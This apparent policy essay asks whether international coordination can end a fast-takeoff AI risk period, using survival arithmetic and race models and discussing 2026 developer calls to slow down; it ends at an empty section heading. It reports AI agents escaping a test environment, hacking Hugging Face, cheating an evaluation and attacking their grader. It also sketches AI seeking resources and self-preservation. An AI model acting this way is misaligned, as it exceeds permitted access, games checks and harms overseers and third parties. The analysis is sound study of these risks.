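# Whether international coordination can end the risk period of a fast AI takeoff, and whether it survives government involvement

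## What a fast-takeoff risk period is and what it would take to end one

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat its speed as a key difference between the futures that could follow human-level AI. Here a fast takeoff means one that lasts between a few weeks and about two years, too quick for institutions to correct mistakes along the way. The usual explanation of how one could happen is self-improvement. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design better machines than people can (quoted in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Its end point would be superintelligence, meaning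 AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A fast takeoff is dangerous because of the control problem, the task of building a very capable AI that does what its makers intend and stays open to correction. Nobody has shown a method that works on a system far more capable than its overseers. During a slow takeoff, researchers could study and fix failures in somewhat weaker systems. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duties of states under international law, points out that a fast takeoff would leave very little time for this unless someone had already solved the problem.

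Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Oxford, sketched one route to disaster in his lecture slides *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (2014). A user accidentally misuses a system that is extremely good at inference and planning. The system then pursues goals that help with almost any task, such as acquiring resources and preserving itself, and the side effects spread across the world. One such use might well pass without incident, but Dewey adds that an accidental catastrophe becomes likely over many uses.

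### Dewey's argument of 2015

Dewey (2015) starts from that remark about many uses in the book chapter *Long-term strategies for ending existential risk from fast takeoff*. Dewey supposes that at some future point each AI development project carries some existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin on that scale. If so, humanity's chance of survival decays exponentially until something ends the period of risk. The argument holds even if no project is reckless and each one's risk is low, as long as the risk keeps recurring. The risk period is the time during which people are running, or could start, projects that could cause a catastrophic fast takeoff.

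Dewey says that an effective strategy for ending the period has to be resilient to government involvement, since governments may nationalise, regulate or restrict AI projects. This is hard to achieve because a company's promise to hold back a model gives little assurance once a ministry runs the company, and a plan that relies on one careful laboratory's lead fails if a regulator halts that laboratory while its rivals carry on.

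Controlling an AI takes work beyond building one, so a careless project has less to do than a careful one. Many projects may also be unable or unwilling to invest in a robust solution, either because they lack the money and skill or because a rival is close behind. Publishing a solution to the control problem would therefore not end the risk period by itself. Someone would still have to make sure that the remaining projects used it or stopped.

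Dewey argues that a strategy could draw on the capabilities of powerful AI itself and on the incentives and abilities that governments will have to reduce the risk. Governments could therefore help carry out a plan as well as disrupt one. Dewey says that four classes of strategy could "plausibly" end the risk period.

International coordination, which the following sections examine, has states jointly stop or control risky projects. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a sovereign AI as a superintelligent AI that acts independently on a global scale. Such an AI could itself prevent dangerous projects, provided that its makers had solved the control problem before switching it on. In an AI-empowered project, people stay in charge and use a powerful AI to gain the ability to stop everyone else's dangerous work. The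 same paper discusses a similar idea, the "AI Nanny", which is a worldwide control system that does not improve itself. Another decisive technological advantage could also give one actor this ability. For instance, a nuclear power could use narrow AI to strengthen its first-strike capability and unify the world before superintelligence arrived.

The last three all let one actor, human or machine, overrule the rest of the world. A large part of coordination's appeal is that it avoids this. Without such an actor, though, coordination is also the option most exposed to politics, because it works only while many governments continue to support it.

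### The arithmetic of survival

If each project carries an independent risk p, the chance of surviving n projects is (1 − p)^n. The true value of p is unknown, so the figures here are illustrative. With a 5% risk per project, the chance of surviving 20 projects is about 36%. With a 1% risk, it is about 82% after 20 projects and about 37% after 100. Making each project five times safer therefore allows about five times as many projects before the chance of survival falls to the same level. Five developers that each start two risky projects a year would reach 100 projects in a decade.

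Measuring risk per unit of time is often more convenient than measuring it per project. The hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If H is the total hazard over the years, the chance of survival is e^(−H). Long-run survival therefore depends on whether H keeps growing or levels off. We can compare three possible paths for a hazard that starts at 0.10 a year.

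| Course of the hazard | Survival after 10 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.10 a year | 37% | under 0.01% | zero |
| 0.10 divided by the number of the year (0.10, 0.05, 0.033 ...) | 75% | 60% | zero |
| Halves every year (0.10, 0.05, 0.025 ...) | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the bottom row, the yearly hazards add up to 0.2, so survival settles near 82%. In the middle row, the hazard falls every year and reaches a tenth of one per cent by the hundredth year, yet the total still grows without limit. The hazard therefore has to fall fast enough to keep the total small.

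In the same calculation, nearly all of a pause's value comes from what people do during it. If the hazard stays at 0.10 a year for thirty years, the chance of survival is about 5%. A ten-year pause that cuts the hazard to 0.01 a year, after which development resumes exactly as before, raises the thirty-year chance to about 12%. If researchers make enough progress on control during the same pause that the hazard halves every year once development resumes, the chance rises to about 74%.

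Lowering the hazard gives people more time, but it ends the risk period only if the total hazard over all the time that follows stays small. Every proposal for coordination should be judged by this distinction.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the risks are independent and that p is a fixed number. Much of the uncertainty about AI is shared between projects. Suppose there are even odds that control is easy, with no risk at all, or hard, with a 10% risk per project. The first project then carries an average risk of 5%, as before, but the chance of surviving 20 projects is 56% instead of 36%, and it approaches 50% as the number of projects grows. Each safe project is also evidence that control is easy. After 20 of them, the probability that it is hard has dropped from one half to about one in nine. A long safe record could therefore, in principle, show that the danger was never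 there. But later projects build more capable systems, and a safe record with weaker systems may be weak evidence about the next one.

### When an agreement could stop being needed

Two things could let an international agreement lapse, or at least stop mattering, without the danger returning. One is a reliable solution to the control problem that everyone able to run an AI project uses. Turchin and colleagues call a method that makes one AI safe a "local" solution, and a method that covers any potential AI in the world a "global" one. A local solution is not enough on its own, because other AIs may appear without it. It becomes global only if something spreads it, and they name an international agreement as one way to do so. On this view, an agreement would limit the danger while researchers find the method, then help to impose it.

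The other option is enforcement that never stops. Turchin and colleagues are pessimistic about this in the same paper. They think that only a powerful global government could make a ban on self-improving AI workable, and that a United Nations agency with the necessary powers would amount to a world government built to contain AI. They see little support for one unless a spectacular accident happened first.

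A permanent agreement also needs a very low annual chance of collapse. With a 2% chance each year, an agreement has roughly even odds of lasting 34 years and about a 36% chance of lasting 50. Collapse would return the hazard to the level set by the chips and knowledge the world had accumulated by then, though it would not itself be a catastrophe.

Cruder ways of stopping AI run into the same difficulty. Turchin and colleagues consider closing the world's chip factories, of which they counted around 200, but note that enough computers may already exist to build advanced AI. They also consider destroying electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, which could cause mass starvation. Even then, civilisation might recover and regain the ability to build AI, so the problem would probably return.

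### Will takeoff be fast?

Dewey's argument applies only if a fast takeoff poses a risk, so the likelihood of one matters. When the chapter appeared, some critics doubted that superintelligence would come at all. *Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2016), which contains Dewey's chapter, also presents Bishop's view that machines would never reach such abilities because they lack consciousness, understanding and insight. The debate has since shifted to how fast takeoff would be. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues in detail against a runaway takeoff, but begins by granting that narrow superintelligence already exists.

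The classic argument for a slow takeoff is that somebody will build a slightly worse version of a transformative AI before anybody builds the real thing. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that the slightly worse version would already have transformed the economy and military power, so transformative AI would not arrive in an otherwise ordinary world. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson later estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson gave about a 10% chance that this would take under three months, 25% under a year and 50% under three years, but warned that the figures were not robust. These estimates put the chance of a fast takeoff, meaning one that takes under two years, between 25% and 50%.

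According to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, AI systems did 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, cites this figure. It argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands, because AI systems can be copied.

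Whether that produces an explosion depends on the return to research effort, which the paper calls r. If AI does all the research, doubling the effort yields r doublings in what the AI workforce can do. When r is 0.5, the first doubling leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, and the gains shrink away. When r is above 1, each round is larger than the last. Dong (2026), in *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper*, a report for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, gives the paper's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three subfields of AI research. If research were fully automated and such returns persisted, the result could be a fast takeoff, with the pace of progress rising tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of today's progress would then take about five weeks. Those who argue this could happen do not present it as certain. Olson (2026), in *"Window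 for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists obstacles they think could prevent it, including limits on computing power, work that resists automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

Naam thinks these brakes already outweigh the self-improvement loop. On Naam's reading of the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, because ideas get harder to find and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam still expects very rapid progress and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether returns estimated from past research would still hold if AI labour became abundant and outgrew the computers available for experiments, and no one has yet tested this.

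The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check the strongest evidence.

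Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Salvaggio instead points to METR's close ties to the industry and to the IPO that Anthropic was preparing when the findings came out. The redactions and the commercial interest are good reasons to hold the estimate loosely, but weaker reasons to expect the true figure to be zero. Still, a doubling of pace is far short of a tenfold rise, and a company can double its pace once without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. The evidence therefore makes a fast takeoff hard to dismiss as a premise for policy, though it does not establish that one is coming.

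A slower takeoff could also leave governments too little time to respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. They maintain in a summary of the same title that this holds even without a self-improvement loop in software. To illustrate the strain on decision-makers, they imagine the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Negotiators who began work on an AI treaty only after such an acceleration had started would face similar time pressure.

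METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July 2026 models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. In Dewey's terms, the hazard from those models was still small, but projects that could raise it were already under way.

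## Why developers and states break agreements: models of the AI race

An agreement to hold back risky projects has to survive the temptation to defect, which means breaking it openly or secretly to gain on those who keep it. A small game illustrates how strong that temptation can be.

Two developers compete for a prize of 100, which goes to whichever builds a powerful AI first. The loser gets nothing, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%, so each can expect 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 = 47.5. A developer that rushes against a careful rival wins 90% of the time, but the risk of disaster rises. If both rush, their chances are even again and the risk is higher still. The table shows what each developer can expect under two sets of risks.

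| What they do | Risk of disaster (lower-risk game) | Expected winnings | Risk of disaster (higher-risk game) | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5% | 47.5 each | 5% | 47.5 each |
| One rushes | 25% | 67.5 for the rusher, 7.5 for the other | 60% | 36 for the rusher, 4 for the other |
| Both rush | 50% | 25 each | 70% | 15 each |

In the lower-risk game, each developer does best by rushing, whatever its rival does. Rushing gets it 67.5 instead of 47.5 against a careful rival, and 25 instead of 7.5 against one that rushes. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers rush and get 25, although both could have had 47.5. Promises do not help, because each side gains by breaking its promise even when it is sure the other will keep its own.

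In the higher-risk game, a developer that rushes against a careful rival has an expected payoff of only 36, so it does better to be careful too. If the rival rushes, rushing is still the better choice, because it yields 15 rather than 4. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which both sides want the careful outcome but each needs to be confident that the other will be careful. With these numbers, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than about 49% likely to be careful.

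The game changes from one to the other when the risk from a single rusher passes about 47%. But developers act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ. A developer that believes the lower figures will rush whatever its rival does. A rival that believes the higher figures and expects this will also rush, even though it thinks disaster is 70% likely. Both can also end up rushing when both believe the higher figures but each thinks the other believes the lower ones. Evidence of danger therefore supports an agreement only if both developers accept it and each knows that the other does.

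### Racing to the Precipice

Developers in this game have only two options, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), any number of teams choose exactly how much risk to take. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

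The maximum μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all precautions gains an advantage equal to the gap in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams when μ is 1, and half that gap when μ is 2.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If enmity is 0, teams don't care who succeeds, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

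When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. With n teams, the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose full safety.

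*Each team knows only its own capability.* A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so weaker teams take more risk.

When every team has full information, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to set its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. This is worth doing as long as the leader's safety is above Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the leader lowers its safety to that level. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster.

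The formulas give these overall risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

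Surprisingly, the risk in the model is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between teams and on how much skill matters.

The percentages are not forecasts. They are high partly because, in the model, a disaster is no worse for a team than getting nothing, and at full enmity no worse than coming second. The model also leaves out most of what an agreement does, because teams choose once and cannot react to each other afterwards. Armstrong and colleagues still suggest merging teams, building trust and agreeing to move away from the equilibrium.

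### When it helps to know a rival's strength

The parties to any agreement with inspections will learn something about each other's capabilities, so the result on information matters. That result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. Its "decisiveness" parameter, m, measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and when m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

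Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability. But openness about all capabilities is now more dangerous than secrecy only in highly decisive races, and in the main simulation it becomes more dangerous at m = 6. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners gains little even against a close rival. Openness also shows weak competitors that they are far behind, so they stop taking risks.

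Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 made a narrow Soviet lead public, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. They also cite the missile race of the Sputnik era as a case where secrecy did harm. Soviet leaders boasted about missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961, the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to their 40.

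This last case fits the model only partly, because secrecy may explain why the race began but not why it continued. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew that it was ahead.

The atomic bomb is a better example of rising decisiveness. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and funding and secrecy had increased. If AI follows this pattern, an agreement will be hardest to keep when the parties can tell they are close to their goal.

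Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the losing side run risky tests, which is closer to Dewey's scenario of many projects that each carry some risk. Both sides then spend less on safety because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

### What firms stand to gain

Companies race to earn revenue and because moving early lets them lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that such pressure is normally kept in check by customers who avoid unsafe products, courts that award damages, and regulators. All three checks are weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm would fall on outsiders, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay.

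Askell and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. Latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneers' research, and where that is true, firms have less reason to rush. Employees of AI companies and investors in them care about more than profit, and some employees have pressed their firms over the social effects of their products. Askell and colleagues treat firms as pure profit-seekers only to see how bad things could get.

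On their analysis, a firm is more likely to cooperate when it trusts the others to do so, when everyone gains a lot from cooperation and loses a lot if it fails, and when the firm would lose little if the others didn't cooperate and gain little by not cooperating itself. Outsiders can change most of these conditions. In the lower-risk game above, an expected penalty of just over 20 for rushing would make being careful a firm's best choice whatever its rival did. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to be above 40.

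A government can supply that penalty. Askell and colleagues compare self-regulation schemes in the American nuclear power and chemical industries. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, and they suggest this may be because a public regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. The chemical scheme had no such backing. In this case, government involvement probably strengthened a voluntary arrangement.

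Firms that deal with each other repeatedly can also reward restraint and punish cheating. But punishment takes time, and Askell and colleagues note that very rapid AI development would make the race more like a game played once. In a takeoff lasting a few weeks, a defector could win before anyone responded.

When leaders of American AI companies endorsed slower development in September 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh asked whether profit alone could sustain it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. A firm is "pacing" when it advances no faster than safety knowledge does.

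Suppose the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Suppose also that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, while its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, racing brings enough extra growth to be worth the risk, and lasting restraint is impossible. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable, as in the assurance game. Above 1, pacing remains stable but constant racing does not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. These firms count only their own lost profits, and restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

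Pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can see its rival's progress only once the rival releases a model. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before the other reacts, so in much of the middle range pacing survives only if the delay is short. Openness did harm in the 2013 model, but it helps here because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Inspections are therefore useful to parties who can respond to cheating, but if an agreement has already failed, the same information could make a close race worse.

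### What states fear

No outside authority can fine a great power for rushing, and states fear a rival's lead most. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a state that pauses alone always loses security, and the paper concludes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. It adds that strategic defeat is an immediate danger, while the danger of AI with the wrong goals is in the future. This is a plausible account of how governments think, but the model has no term for disaster, so the conclusion follows largely from the premise that only relative power counts.

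Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute enmity between states to existing rivalry and the size of the advantage at stake. They presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. States can also compete for prestige. To win the space race, the United States spent over 4% of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966. Fear of a rival can also persist after the threat has passed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who claims that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent.

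States may show restraint when their rivalry is moderate. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state whose rival is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI. The outcome depends mainly on how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with how good it would be to win.

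According to the model, a joint pause between evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing while the other side races makes sense only when that ratio is above about 8.9. Between those two values, the race is an assurance game, in which each state does better to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. If the loser would still get 30% of the benefits, a joint pause is stable from a ratio of about 0.8.

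If one state is ahead and would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once the ratio passes about 1.4. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until the ratio reaches about 3.6, because racing gives it a chance it would not otherwise have. In this model, the laggard is therefore more likely to break an agreement.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see losing control as damaging, and cite opinion polls, expert statements, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new AI safety institutes. This evidence is fairly weak, since signing a declaration requires far less sacrifice than giving up a lead. They also acknowledge that a state is not a single player. An American government has to think about the next election, which can lead it to put short-term gains ahead of long-term national interests. *Artificial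 General Intelligence*, a 2018 workshop paper by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, similarly warns against treating China as one actor with one plan.

Governments have more reason than companies both to avoid a disaster and to fear coming second, because a state can lose its population, while a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a government takes over a private project, both motives become stronger, and the models do not show which would have more influence.

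### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. According to the paper, the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that controlling it gives a state the power to dominate all others, that a nation's safety depends on who gains that power, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

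If all of this is true, a state that holds back still faces most of the risk of disaster from its rival's project, and the rival is now also likely to win. In the lower-risk game, the state that holds back gets 7.5 instead of 25. Other arguments for speed are that the benefits of AGI would arrive sooner, that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help them, and that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a decisive one. *Racing to the Precipice* adds that when capabilities are public, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions and still win. A state that expects to be more careful than its rival could therefore argue that widening its lead makes everyone safer.

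Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is much more dangerous than this assumes. Even AI that does what its makers intend could lead to misuse, to a preventive war by a state that fears defeat, or to a gradual loss of human control. A race leaves less time to develop laws and treaties that might prevent these outcomes. Racing also undermines the safety research that is meant to make it acceptable. A test that finds a model dangerous is of little use to a developer that cannot stop, and if progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models.

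They also doubt that the winner would dominate. To do so, it might need a very large lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing its models or by sabotage. The threat of sabotage would also lower the reward for racing alone. An intelligence explosion might produce such a lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI.

They track the argument by changing the payoffs step by step. Only the order of the numbers is meant to carry weight.

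| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further gains | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the last is an assurance game. Most of the argument is about the dangers of a race and doubts about the prize, but these points support only the payoffs in the third row. In that row, racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races, so a cautious state would still race. Only the step to the last row makes restraint clearly worthwhile, and it assumes that the two sides can verify and enforce an agreement. The reply therefore makes a strong case for seeking an agreement, but it cannot show that one would hold.

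In every row, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. They argue that the race had not yet begun, citing low government investment in the most advanced systems, the movement of researchers between countries and the many models whose weights anyone could download. They think a state that starts racing may cause the race it fears. This is a fair objection to calling a race inevitable, but their evidence is from 2025, and the pressure to race should grow as AGI gets closer.

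Even if a state is certain that its rival will race, whether it should race too depends on how much risk a second racer adds. Suppose that a disaster gives each side a payoff of −100 instead of 0. In the lower-risk game, a second racer raises the risk from 25% to 50%. A state whose rival races can then expect −17.5 if it is careful and −25 if it races, so it should hold back. But if the first racer alone brings the risk to 45%, being careful yields −39.5, and joining the race is better. Advocates of racing need the second racer to add little risk, and nobody has measured how much it adds.

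## The developers' call to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and code. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), OpenAI said the agents were pursuing a narrow testing goal and had found secret information they could use to cheat on the evaluation. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that models had access to a shared message board during months of training, which OpenAI noticed only after the break-in.

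The damage was small, but the incident strengthened the case for slowing down, which some developers were already making. In early June, Anthropic had called for developers to slow or suspend their work (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026). In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might need to slow down voluntarily. At about the same time, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help pace the automation of AI development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had common safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority (quoted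 in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

That week, two former Anthropic researchers publicly explained why they had left. One of them, Joe Benton, described colleagues who feel they can either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. In the race models, a careful developer faces the same choice when it expects its rivals to rush.

### Amodei's plan

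Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, changed his position in the answer he published on 12 September. In January he had thought slowing down was essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA*). Anthropic had also argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who led the race without creating the wider deliberation it thought was missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

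Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He also warns against treating the incident as one company's failure, since other companies, including Anthropic, had had similar but less severe incidents.

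Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the relevant failures. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and researchers spent that time on alignment. The benefit therefore comes from the research, as in the earlier calculation, where a pause did little unless the hazard kept falling afterwards.

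Pacing, as Amodei defines it, does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
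2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately and on its own, but made the other two depend on other companies and governments. Puel describes this as the first time a laboratory had promised unilateral measures, but calls the measures modest.

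The plan's treatment of China explains much of this caution. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give American developers time while preserving their commercial advantage and the country's lead. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* had earlier argued that democracies must lead in AI and that export controls on chips help to keep them ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei mostly asserts the danger of a Chinese lead rather than demonstrating it. A small advantage in models might not amount to military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

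Other executives responded within hours, but they endorsed different things. Altman committed OpenAI to admitting embedded evaluators and said the company would have more to share soon. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right" but made no specific commitment. Neither promised to train models more slowly. In October, Altman briefed OpenAI's staff on three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

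### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise that Altman and Amodei shared, to bring in independent evaluators, produced results soonest. Amodei had named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator. Anthropic promised its evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops, and had begun working with them by the end of November. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto these evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

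Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) thinks the comparison undermines the proposal, because the government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs them with large fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic's own funders pay them as much as its engineers, they are hardly independent. If they earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse, more than modern banking supervision.

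METR's record so far only partly supports this objection. METR told readers that Anthropic had redacted most of the strongest evidence on the pace of Anthropic's research, which an evaluator captured by the company would probably have kept quiet about. But the redactions stayed in place, and METR has no power to stop a training run. Evaluators can reveal that a company has broken a promise, but someone else has to penalize the company for it.

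### The antitrust problem

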